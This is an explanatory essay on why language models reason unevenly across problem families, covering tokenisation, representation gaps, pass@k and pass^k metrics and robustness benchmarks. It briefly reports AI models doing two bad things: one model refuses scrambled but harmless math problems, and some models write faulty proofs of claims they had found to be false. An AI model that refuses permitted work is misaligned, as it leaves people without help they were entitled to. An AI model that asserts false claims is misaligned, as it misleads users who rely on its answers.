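# Why language models reason unevenly across kinds of problem, and how much notation and wording matter

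## What it means to reason robustly across kinds of problem

People now use language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce more text, to work through problems in mathematics, logic, programming and science, with uneven success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged". In 2025 the best of them solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, while leading systems still made mistakes in counting the objects in a picture. On a smaller scale, a model can solve a problem written one way and fail when the same problem is written another way.

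Robust reasoning here means that a model's answers stay correct when something changes that should not affect its ability to solve the problem. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which changes those are.

### How a language model takes in a problem and answers it

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Designers choose the tokens mainly to compress text well, and they split numbers in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for each number of up to three digits. A Qwen model therefore receives 360 as three tokens, and a newer Llama model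 receives it as one.

Notation has the same effect. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, shows that equivalent ways of writing the unit "cubic metres" split into different numbers of pieces. Accuracy also fell when the testers spelled out numbers ("fifteen" for 15), even in English. Two texts that a person would treat as the same can therefore be quite different inputs to a model. The model may still answer both the same way, but it has to learn that they are equivalent.

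Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a program can confirm that an answer is right, as it often can in mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers automatically, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

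Developers have also trained some models, called reasoning models, to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The model produces each new token from the text so far, including this working, so later steps can use intermediate results it has already written.

### One problem in three representations

A problem family is a set of problems that share a subject or structure, such as graph colouring, plane geometry or algebra questions about travel. An instance is one problem in the family, with its own numbers. The representation is the wording, notation or encoding that presents the instance to a model.

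*Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that five models had to solve in several forms. In the story form, George takes a bus out of town at an average of 20 miles per hour and walks back at an average of 3, the whole trip lasts six hours, and the model must find how far he went. In the equation form, the model must solve x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. Another form describes an unknown number in words, and the model must find the number that, multiplied by the sum of one twentieth and one third, gives 6.

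Let x be the distance one way, in miles. The ride out takes x/20 hours and the walk back takes x/3, so

$$\frac{x}{20}+\frac{x}{3}=x\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=\frac{23x}{60}=6, \qquad x=\frac{360}{23}\approx 15.65.$$

The equation form appears in the middle of that line, and the sentence is the same equation in words. One calculation answers all three. (George spends about 47 minutes on the bus and five hours and 13 minutes on foot.)

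However, the three forms require different work. Anyone who starts from the story has to know that time is distance divided by speed, and has to interpret "how far" as the one-way distance. A reader who takes it to mean the round trip will answer 720/23, which is a defensible answer. Someone given the equation doesn't have to do either step. If a model does better on the equation, it may have trouble turning prose into algebra, which is part of solving the story problem and not just a quirk of notation.

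Nath and colleagues measure sensitivity of this kind with the representation gap. Write A<sub>r</sub> for the share of problems that a model answers correctly in representation r. Then

$$G=\max_r A_r-\min_r A_r.$$

Suppose a model solves 41 of 50 problems when they are written as stories, 46 when they are written as equations and 43 when they are written as sentences. Its accuracies are 82%, 92% and 86%, so the gap between its highest and lowest accuracy is 10 percentage points.

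Chance tends to produce a gap even when a model is equally accurate in every form, because the gap can never be negative. If each answer were an independent draw, a model with a true accuracy of 86% in all three forms would show an average gap of about eight points over 50 problems.

The representation gap can also miss real changes, because it compares totals. A model that fails ten problems as stories and a different ten as equations has a gap of zero between the two forms, even though changing the form changed the outcome on twenty problems. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (2026) addresses this by recording which of each problem's Euclidean, coordinate and vector versions a model got right. The gap also depends on how a model is prompted. In the same study, the two strongest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a gap of 14 points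 under direct questioning and only 2 points under a different prompting procedure.

### Repeated attempts at the same text

Models usually produce text with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The table shows four attempts at each of four problems, with three scores calculated from them underneath.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Problem D | Average |
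|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong | |
| Attempt 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | |
| Attempt 3 | right | right | right | wrong | |
| Attempt 4 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | |
| pass@1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 44% |
| pass@2 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 58% |
| pass^2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 29% |

The score pass@1 is the share of problems solved on a single attempt, pass@k the share solved at least once in k attempts, and pass^k the share solved on every one of k attempts. For a problem with c correct answers in n attempts, the standard estimates are

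$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. The formulas count groups of k attempts. Problem B has six possible pairs of attempts. Five of them contain at least one right answer, and only one contains two.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for simulated customer-service work. They argued that pass@k suits tasks like coding, where a test program can pick the good attempt out of several, but that every customer needs the first attempt to work. GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

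The second number, 25%, is bad for a shop, but it also shows that performance was uneven even within one narrow family of tasks. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power). Instead, it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

A model can also improve on one score but not on another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on five kinds of business task. Its pass@1 rose on all five, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support, but with 20 attempts allowed, the two versions performed almost the same.

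Repeating the same problems is no substitute for testing more problems. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

All of these scores keep the text of the problem fixed, so a model could have a perfect pass^k on the bus story and still fail to solve the equation every time.

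### Why a fall in accuracy can mean different things

Researchers test robustness by altering problems and watching what happens to accuracy. What they can conclude depends on the alteration.

Some changes to a problem don't affect its answer. If the unknown is called d instead of x, or George is renamed Maria, the distance is still 360/23 miles and the steps to find it are the same. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made this kind of change to 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They replaced variable names with descriptive words, unrelated words, misleading words or random strings of letters. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the new names are the likely cause, since the mathematics is the same.

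An apparent failure of reasoning can also come from the answer checker. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote quantities as decimals, fractions, percentages and other forms. Performance appeared to collapse under strict checking, but Atta-Duncan traced most of the drop to a checker that could not parse scientific notation written with a multiplication sign.

Other changes keep the method but alter the answer. If the bus averages 10 miles per hour, the walk averages 2 and the trip takes five hours, then x(1/10 + 1/2) = 5, so x is 25/3 miles. Nath and colleagues tested this version too, but sensibly excluded such variants from the representation gap because they change the problem itself as well as how it is written.

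A fall in accuracy when a word problem's numbers change has more than one possible cause. In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) divide solving a word problem into two steps, translating the text into operations and performing them. New numbers don't change the translation but can make the arithmetic harder. In their tests of two small models from 2024, accuracy at plain addition fell as the numbers got longer and needed more carrying. The model may also have seen the original problem and its answer in training. Such contamination would inflate the original score, and the lower score on new numbers would be more accurate.

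Hao and colleagues went further and changed the mathematical setting while keeping the plan of the proof. Across 18 models, the median drop was 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 for renaming. They conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying a plan over to a new setting. That may be right, but changing the setting can also change the calculations. In their own example, the original problem asks for the best proportions for a buoy and ends in a height-to-radius ratio of (2/5)√5, while the rewritten one ends in a cubic equation whose root is about 1.552. A model could carry the plan over correctly and still make a mistake solving the cubic.

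An added clause is the hardest change to interpret, because it may alter the problem's meaning. Suppose the story also mentions that George rested for half an hour on the way back. If his average of 3 miles per hour includes the rest, the answer stays the same. If it doesn't, he was moving for only five and a half hours, and the answer is 330/23 miles. So it isn't clear that a model that gives the second answer has reasoned badly.

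The best-known test of this sort is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which uses variants of grade-school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant clauses like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

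That reading is fair for the kiwi problem, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but many added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) had one model write 945 clauses that were meant to be irrelevant and another model audit them, and only 117 passed. Three models, including GPT-4o, showed no detectable drop in accuracy on those 117. The original clauses were never published, so this result can't establish what went wrong in 2024. It does show that a test of whether models ignore irrelevant information can easily end up testing how they handle ambiguity.

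A distracting clause that contains a number can affect a model through both its meaning and the extra digits. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing each distracting clause with filler that contains the same digits but suggests no calculation. When models wrote out their working, the filler lowered scores by about 5 points, roughly half the loss caused by the distracting clauses. The rest of the loss came from how the models interpreted the clause.

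### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the unevenness, and more than one of them can be true. The first is that a model's methods are tied to the names, wording and notation common in its training text, and work less well when these change. The second is that the measurements are faulty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) argues this about GSM-Symbolic, having found that only 8 of 20 models' scores changed significantly and that the new problems contained larger numbers. The third is that some problem families need longer chains of dependent steps or larger searches than others, however they are written. The fourth is that training is uneven, so models do best on the families covered by their training text and verifiable rewards.

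## How much performance differs between kinds of problem

Any explanation of the unevenness has to fit the size and pattern of the differences between kinds of problem. In some tests of mathematics, scores in the best and worst fields are only a few percentage points apart, but in one test they are 70 points apart. Which fields are hard also varies from test to test.

### Mathematics by field

Olympiad problems fall into algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) collected 501 problems from 2025 competitions, mainly to see whether models would "prove" false versions of them, but they also gave eleven models the originals. The models did substantially better in algebra than in the other three fields, which were roughly level, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 did comparatively well in number theory and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b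 did well in geometry. Petrov and colleagues attribute the lead in algebra to the models' strength in symbolic manipulation, since solution methods in algebra are more standard and algorithmic.

The ranking of the fields changed when the statements were false. Models accepted false claims less often in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics, so number theory joined the stronger fields on this task. In geometry, some open models started with an algebraic approach, found that it contradicted the claim, and then wrote a faulty classical proof of the claim anyway.

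Results differed on the Korean university entrance exam. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) typed up the mathematics paper within two hours of its release on 13 November 2025. They gave it to 24 models that had all been released before the exam, so the questions could not have been in their training data. Human candidates answer a common part and one of three elective papers, but the models answered all three electives. Their average scores out of 100 were 77.7 in calculus, 79.2 in geometry, 83.9 on the common part and 84.7 in probability and statistics. Pyeon and colleagues attribute the low calculus score to complex symbolic manipulation and long chains of reasoning. GPT-5 Codex answered every question correctly.

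Models also did badly on calculus at a more advanced level. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, wrote 1,500 new multiple-choice questions for master's courses and tested eight models on them. Seven models scored highest in probability, and five scored lowest in vector calculus. GPT-5 scored 99.1% in probability and 77.9% in vector calculus. Here too, the suggested reason is trouble with symbolic manipulation. Raimondi and colleagues found many sign mistakes, wrong partial derivatives and misapplied chain rules in the wrong answers on vector calculus.

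The widest gaps appear when models write proofs for a computer to check. Lean is a programming language for such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gathered 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields and translated 298 of them into Lean. The best system, Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean proofs, solved 22% overall. It solved 7 of the 10 problems in number theory, 13 of the 20 in linear algebra, 1 of the 25 in functional analysis and none in topology. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, solved 14% overall. Codex and the other 14 systems also failed every topology problem.

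For most of the problems, Yuan and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea would help most. One problem asks for the expected time until a random walk reaches one of two limits, and the right choice is the optional stopping theorem. Codex scored 100% on the multiple-choice questions in topology.

| Test | Models | What they had to produce | Best field | Worst field |
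|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | eleven, from 2025 | final answers and written proofs | algebra | none clearly |
| Pyeon and colleagues | average of 24, from 2025 | exam answers | probability and statistics (84.7) | calculus (77.7) |
| Raimondi and colleagues | GPT-5 | one of three options | probability (99.1%) | vector calculus (77.9%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, Lean | Codex with GPT-5.4 | a computer-checked proof | number theory (40%) | topology (0%) |
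| Yuan and colleagues, multiple choice | Codex with GPT-5.4 | the most useful theorem or idea | geometry and topology (100%) | linear algebra (65%) |

Probability was easier for models than calculus on both the Korean exam and the master's-level questions. But in Lean, Goedel-Prover-V2 did about equally well in the two subjects (20% and 19%).

The explanations conflict more than the scores do. Models are supposed to be strong in algebra because they are good at symbolic manipulation, and weak in calculus because they are bad at it. Symbolic manipulation explains little by itself if it can account for either a high score or a low one. The two claims could both be true if algebra problems need short, standard manipulations and calculus problems need long ones, with more chances to make a sign error. The real cause would then be the length of the working, which none of the three groups measured.

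### What else changes along with the field

A language model can score differently on algebra and geometry problems for reasons other than the subject. The algebra problems may be easier, ask for a different kind of answer, or be fewer in number.

A field's average score depends heavily on how many of its problems ask for a final answer rather than a proof. Of the olympiad problems that Petrov and colleagues used, 183 ask for a final answer and 318 for a proof. The models averaged about 82% on the final answers and 47% overall, which implies about 27% on the proofs. Another language model graded the proofs, and it sometimes makes mistakes. If half of one field's problems asked for final answers and only a quarter of another's did, the first field would score about 14 points higher even if the models were equally good at both fields.

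The selection of problems also left algebra slightly underrepresented. Petrov and colleagues needed problems with plausible false versions, but many algebra problems are inequalities, and false inequalities are often easy to refute. The remaining algebra problems may be easier or harder than the ones they excluded.

The results from Codex show the effect of answer format more directly, because the same system worked on overlapping sets of problems in two formats. It had to pick the right idea in multiple choice and complete a proof in Lean. Its best field in Lean, number theory, was its second worst in multiple choice. Its two worst fields in Lean, geometry and topology, were its two best in multiple choice. Across all 13 fields, Codex tended to do worse in Lean where it did better in multiple choice, with a rank correlation of about −0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact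 reverse.

One likely reason is that Mathlib covers some fields better than others. Yuan and colleagues had to set aside 23 problems because of gaps in the library. Mathlib lacked several definitions, including Ricci curvature, that were needed to state one theorem about curved spaces. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the specialist provers do well in number theory and linear algebra because their training emphasised formal and competition-style mathematics.

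Another part of the gap comes from the difficulty of writing valid Lean. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Lean's error messages to help it revise its proofs, while keeping the total number of attempts the same. The number of problems it solved rose from one to four in logic and from three to six in real analysis, but did not rise in calculus, linear algebra or topology. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the model scores low in some fields partly because of errors it can correct when shown the compiler's messages.

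The format of the master's-level questions may have hurt vector calculus in particular. Raimondi and colleagues told the closed models to reply with nothing but the number of an option. For the open models, they calculated how probable each model found each option and took the most probable as its answer, so these models had no chance to write out any working. That hardly matters for one of the probability questions, which asks what values a die roll can take after rounding down to an even number. It matters more for a question that asks for a gradient at the point (0, 0, π/2). With the variables renamed, the function is

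$$f(x,y,z)=y^2+\sin x\sin z-\sin y\cos x.$$

A person would differentiate three times and then substitute:

$$\nabla f=\begin{pmatrix}\cos x\sin z+\sin x\sin y\\ 2y-\cos x\cos y\\ \sin x\cos z\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Vector calculus questions like these are hard to answer without written working, so a low score may mean that a model is bad at vector calculus, or only that it struggles when it can't write out the steps. GPT-5 can produce hidden working before it replies. If it did so here, a lack of working can't explain its gap of 21 points.

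Difficulty may also explain some of the variation. In the Korean exam, the models averaged between 93 and 97 on questions worth two or three marks, and 71 on questions worth four. That gap is about three times as large as the one between calculus and probability.

Each of the Korean exam's three elective papers has eight questions, with the same mix of marks and the same number of multiple-choice questions, which makes this the fairest of these comparisons between fields. But eight questions are very few. The calculus and probability averages differ by only 1.8 marks out of 26, and the gap would have vanished if 11 more of the 24 models had solved one particular four-mark calculus question. There is also reason to doubt that calculus itself is the problem, because half of the exam's common part covers limits, differentiation and integration, and the models averaged 83.9 on the common part,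 almost as high as in probability.

Yuan and colleagues did not label the Lean problems by difficulty because they considered the line between undergraduate and graduate material too subjective. Their reason is understandable, but without labels there is no way to compare a topology problem with an equally hard one in number theory.

Even the zero in topology could be due to chance. Some of the published tables list eight topology problems in Lean and others list 28, but eight is more likely because only then do the fields add up to the stated total of 320. If Codex had the same 14% chance of solving each topology problem as it had overall, it would fail all eight about 30% of the time. With 28 problems, it would fail them all about 1% of the time. The 15 other zeros add less evidence than 15 independent results would, because all the systems failed on the same few problems.

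Goedel-Prover-V2 solved seven of ten problems in number theory but only one of 25 in functional analysis. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. Possible causes are the difficulty of the problems, the library and the prover's training.

### Eight families in one minimal logic

A cleaner comparison would give every family the same notation, kind of answer and grader. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, come close to this with ProofGrid, a collection of tests in which models write, check and repair formal proofs. One test contains 300 problems from eight families. Each problem is built from statements named A1, A2 and so on, joined by words like "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the model has to prove a conclusion from the premises. Each ordinary step gives a new statement and lists up to five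 earlier ones it follows from. The model can also make temporary assumptions. A program repairs minor syntax errors and then checks every step.

The easiest family consists of chains of implications. A tiny instance has four premises:

- A1
- if not A2, then not A1
- if A2, then A3
- if A2 and A3, then A4

The goal is to prove A4. The second premise is a disguised way of writing "if A1, then A2". So A1 gives A2, A2 gives A3, and A2 and A3 together give A4. Every step uses facts already available, and the main challenge is keeping track of them.

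In the hardest family, subset-cardinality, the proof depends on counting. One of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's examples can be retold with four students and three projects. Student 1 could join project A or C, student 2 could join A or B, student 3 could join only B, and student 4 could join B or C. Each student must join at least half of the projects open to them, which means at least one. Each project may have at most half of the students who could join it, which means at most one. The students need at least four places, but the projects have at most three, so the rules contradict each other.

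Told as a story, the problem has a one-line proof. The model instead gets nine statements such as "1A or 1C" and "if 1A, then not 2A", with neutral names for the parts, and must prove that eight of them rule out the ninth. None of the statements involves a count. In this small instance, a model can still find the contradiction by following consequences. Student 3 must take B, which forces student 2 into A and student 4 into C, leaving nothing for student 1. In larger instances, the contradiction appears only when many statements are combined, so the model has to reconstruct the count from statements that can only be true or false.

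Scores differ widely between families of problems. Most of the leading models solved nearly all the implication chains, although o3 solved only 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking, only 55%. No model reached 40% on subset-cardinality. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 72%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 53%. The top models' overall scores came mostly from the easier families.

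No single ranking of the families by difficulty holds for every model. One family relies on the fact that if a ring has an odd number of dots and each is red or green, two neighbours must have the same colour. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same overall score (37% and 38%), but GPT-5 solved eight of the 15 ring problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved three. In another family, which uses pyramids of tasks that depend on one another, o3 solved every problem and Grok 4 solved 60%, even though Grok 4's overall score was more than twice o3's.

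Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that structure makes the harder families difficult, because a model has to discover a fact about the whole problem, such as a total or whether that total is odd or even, from statements that each describe only a small part of it. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the pyramids, rings and chains tend to be larger than the problems in the harder families.

The models evidently also knew the basic rules of logic, but still broke them in the middle of long proofs. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", an elementary mistake. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one such step from each logically faulty proof by nine of the strongest models, 928 steps in all, and asked each model whether its own steps were valid. The models rejected every one. A model that always said no would also have scored 100%, since the questions covered only faulty steps, but these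 models gave correct counterexamples as well.

This is much better evidence than a breakdown by mathematical field, but it doesn't isolate a single cause. Unlike the chains and pyramids, for example, the harder families require real reasoning about negation. Some failures also weren't errors of logic. o3 sometimes responded that a problem was too complex and returned an empty proof, and in most of Grok 4's failed proofs, the first error was text the checker couldn't read.

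Familiarity with a kind of problem may also help. In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that the anonymous symbols described a map-colouring puzzle. In one, it found four points that were all connected to each other, which makes a colouring with only three colours impossible. This reasoning is impressive, but it also draws on textbook knowledge, and the model might not have the same advantage on problems that appear in fewer textbooks.

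### Counterexamples as a problem family

Some people divide problems by type of result rather than subject. In an August 2026 essay, the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered whether language models are especially good at finding counterexamples, and found it hard to define a counterexample.

Counterexample problems are hard to separate from other problems. If a counterexample is any single case that refutes a general claim, then the number 2 is a counterexample to "every prime is odd", but it also proves "some prime is even". In the same way, anyone who finds an object with an unusual property has refuted the claim that no such object exists, so the definition covers a large part of mathematics. Counting only the claims that mathematicians had expected to be true would make the classification depend on people's beliefs, and two problems that require identical work could be classified differently.

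Counting successes also wouldn't show whether language models are unusually good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples are often easy to check and make good announcements, while failed searches usually go unreported. To find out, researchers would have to choose the problems in advance and count the failures too.

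## The view that models depend on how a problem is written

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got 33% of these conversions right. When the testers told it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it got none right. For 328, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2. The two formulas are about equally hard to apply, but the first is common on the internet and the second has no particular use.

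McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used results like this one in *Embers of Autoregression* to argue that language models work best when a problem looks like common text. If they are right, models reason unevenly across kinds of problem partly because some kinds look more familiar than others.

### Why common text should be easier

McCoy and colleagues expected that learning to predict internet text would affect how well a model does even on tasks with exactly one right answer. They predicted that a model would do better when the task is common in text and when the answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the wording of the input to matter too, but less.

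The case for the answer's importance rests on Bayes' rule. Write x for the input and y for a possible answer. Then

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits the answer, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and the second should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it gives the right message a fit of 0.9 and a wrong message a fit of 0.1, and the wrong message is 20 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, which favors the wrong message. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's mistakes should look as if it did this multiplication, not that it actually does.

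They tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely jumble of words. In one message, it turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth".

The frequency of the task mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two can hardly be harder than both of the others, but it is rarer, because writers use a shift of one to explain the cipher and Julius Caesar famously used a shift of three.

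The sorting tests best separated the effect of how common a task is from the effect of how hard it is. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. A general difficulty with reversing an order doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%). Those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text.

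McCoy and colleagues said that unfamiliar tasks are harder for models, not impossible. Most of their prompts did not encourage the models to write out their working, and they acknowledged that other prompts could raise the scores a lot.

### Addition in base nine

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made a similar argument using tasks with altered rules, including addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. A model that has learned a general method for addition should be able to use it in any base.

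Take 27 + 62, an example from *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025). In base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. Seven plus two is nine, so write 0 and carry 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100. (In ordinary notation the sum is 25 + 56 = 81, which is nine squared.)

This sum is harder in base 9 because it needs two carries instead of none. Across random two-digit sums, though, the units column carries about as often in base 9 (44% of the time) as in base 10 (45%). Wu and colleagues also checked that models understood the instructions by asking them which number comes next in the base.

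The altered versions of the 11 tasks also included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts from one. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did worse on the altered versions across the tasks, but still beat chance on most of them. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability and also relied on narrow procedures. This conclusion is more moderate than the paper's title suggests, and I think the results support it.

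However, base-9 addition is a different task from base-10 addition. The task also changes in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), where the score of a small model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the premises contradicted known facts. Both results show that models do better on familiar tasks, but neither shows what happens when the same task is written differently.

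### Mitchell's case in 2026

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the argument in June 2026 in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. She asks why a model can answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that people would consider equivalent. She writes that these failures have persisted as models have improved. She traces them to training models to mimic human language, which she contrasts with how people learn by acting in the world.

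Mitchell also argues that standard benchmarks hide the problem. They usually measure only the share of questions a model gets right, and a model can score well on one set of wordings but fail on small variations. People who are good at one task are often good at similar tasks, but she thinks we can't assume the same of AI.

Her criticism of benchmarks is sound, but her main example of sensitivity to wording is the kiwi problem from GSM-Symbolic. That test used 2024 models, and the interpretation of its results is disputed. Newer tests give a better idea of how much her point still applies.

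### How tokens can make two notations unequal

Two notations for the same problem can differ for a model before it does any reasoning, because the tokeniser may split them differently. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. A frequent string such as "prime" therefore tends to become one token, while a rare string such as "emirp" stays in pieces. This is one reason models have an advantage on common text. The token for "prime" appears in many training sentences about numbers, but a model has to infer that the pieces of "emirp" spell "prime" backwards.

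The length of the notation also matters. If a variable's name changes from x to 16 random characters, one token becomes several, and the model has to copy all of them correctly each time it uses the variable.

But models often know how a word is spelled even when they receive it as a single token. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and it got 99.9% right. So its trouble with rare ciphers can't have come simply from not knowing the letters in the words.

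### New wording and new names

The most direct test is to reword a problem without changing its mathematics. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) had Claude and Gemini write four new versions of each of 130 high-school problems, changing the story, phrasing and variable letter but keeping the numbers and answer. A model solving the new versions has nothing to decode and no extra steps to take.

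Among the 34 models tested, GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, equivalent to one problem in 130, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose slightly. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialised for mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. Most of the open models lost a few points, though several of the weakest gained.

Some of these losses may be the fault of the rewrites. In the original of one published example, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, so

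$$\frac{16+4x}{12}=\frac{16+x}{12-x},\qquad x=5.$$

In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob might give y of his signed copies to Alice. Nothing in the problem makes those signed copies first editions, so Alice still has 16 first editions after the gift. The equation becomes

$$\frac{16+4y}{12}=\frac{16}{12-y},\qquad y=8.$$

The answer key still has 5, so a model that read the new version literally would be marked wrong. Kirtane and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand, but missed this one. They also tried four kinds of rewrite and kept the one on which the top models did worst, which would tend to make the losses larger.

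Changing only the variable names leaves less room for such mistakes. Hao and colleagues did this with a set of Putnam problems, in a collection they call PutnamGAP. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the original problems. Its score rose by 1.3 percentage points with descriptive names, but fell by 2.0 with misleading names, 3.8 with unrelated nouns and 4.7 with random strings. Hao and colleagues give 4.7 points as their headline figure for renaming, but this is the worst of the four results, which average a loss of 2.3 points.

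This pattern fits the text-likelihood account well, because gibberish names did the most harm and readable names did none. None of the new names adds a step to the solution, although random strings are harder to copy.

Losses in percentage points can make weak models look more robust than they are. With random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell 5.4 points from 78.3%, a relative loss of about 7%. GPT-4o's score fell only 1.8 points, but from about 6.5%, a relative loss of more than a quarter.

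The best-known result from PutnamGAP is probably o3's 12.9-point drop on "parametric" variants. These variants, such as the buoy problem, change the setting, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of notation.

### Rewrites that add work

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, moved much further from ordinary text. They rewrote the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, in 14 ways. One puts "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers, another spells every word backwards, and others arrange the text in a grid. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to decode the problem before solving it, which adds a task but leaves the mathematics unchanged.

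GPT-5.4 lost 7% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse, with Qwen3-30B losing 47% and Nemotron-7B losing 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the leading models, losing 41.7%. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals, and suspect that the model's safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. If so, the loss is little evidence of how well the model reasons.

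Both models scored much lower on one grid layout than on another. In the first, the text runs from left to right on the first line, from right to left on the second, and so on. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of problems in this form and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. In the second, the text runs down the first column and up the next, and Gemini solved 65% and Qwen about 1%. The rules are about equally simple, but the first grid leaves half the lines readable, while the second puts neighbouring letters on different lines and breaks up almost every familiar token. The second grid also requires more careful tracking of positions, so tokenisation may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

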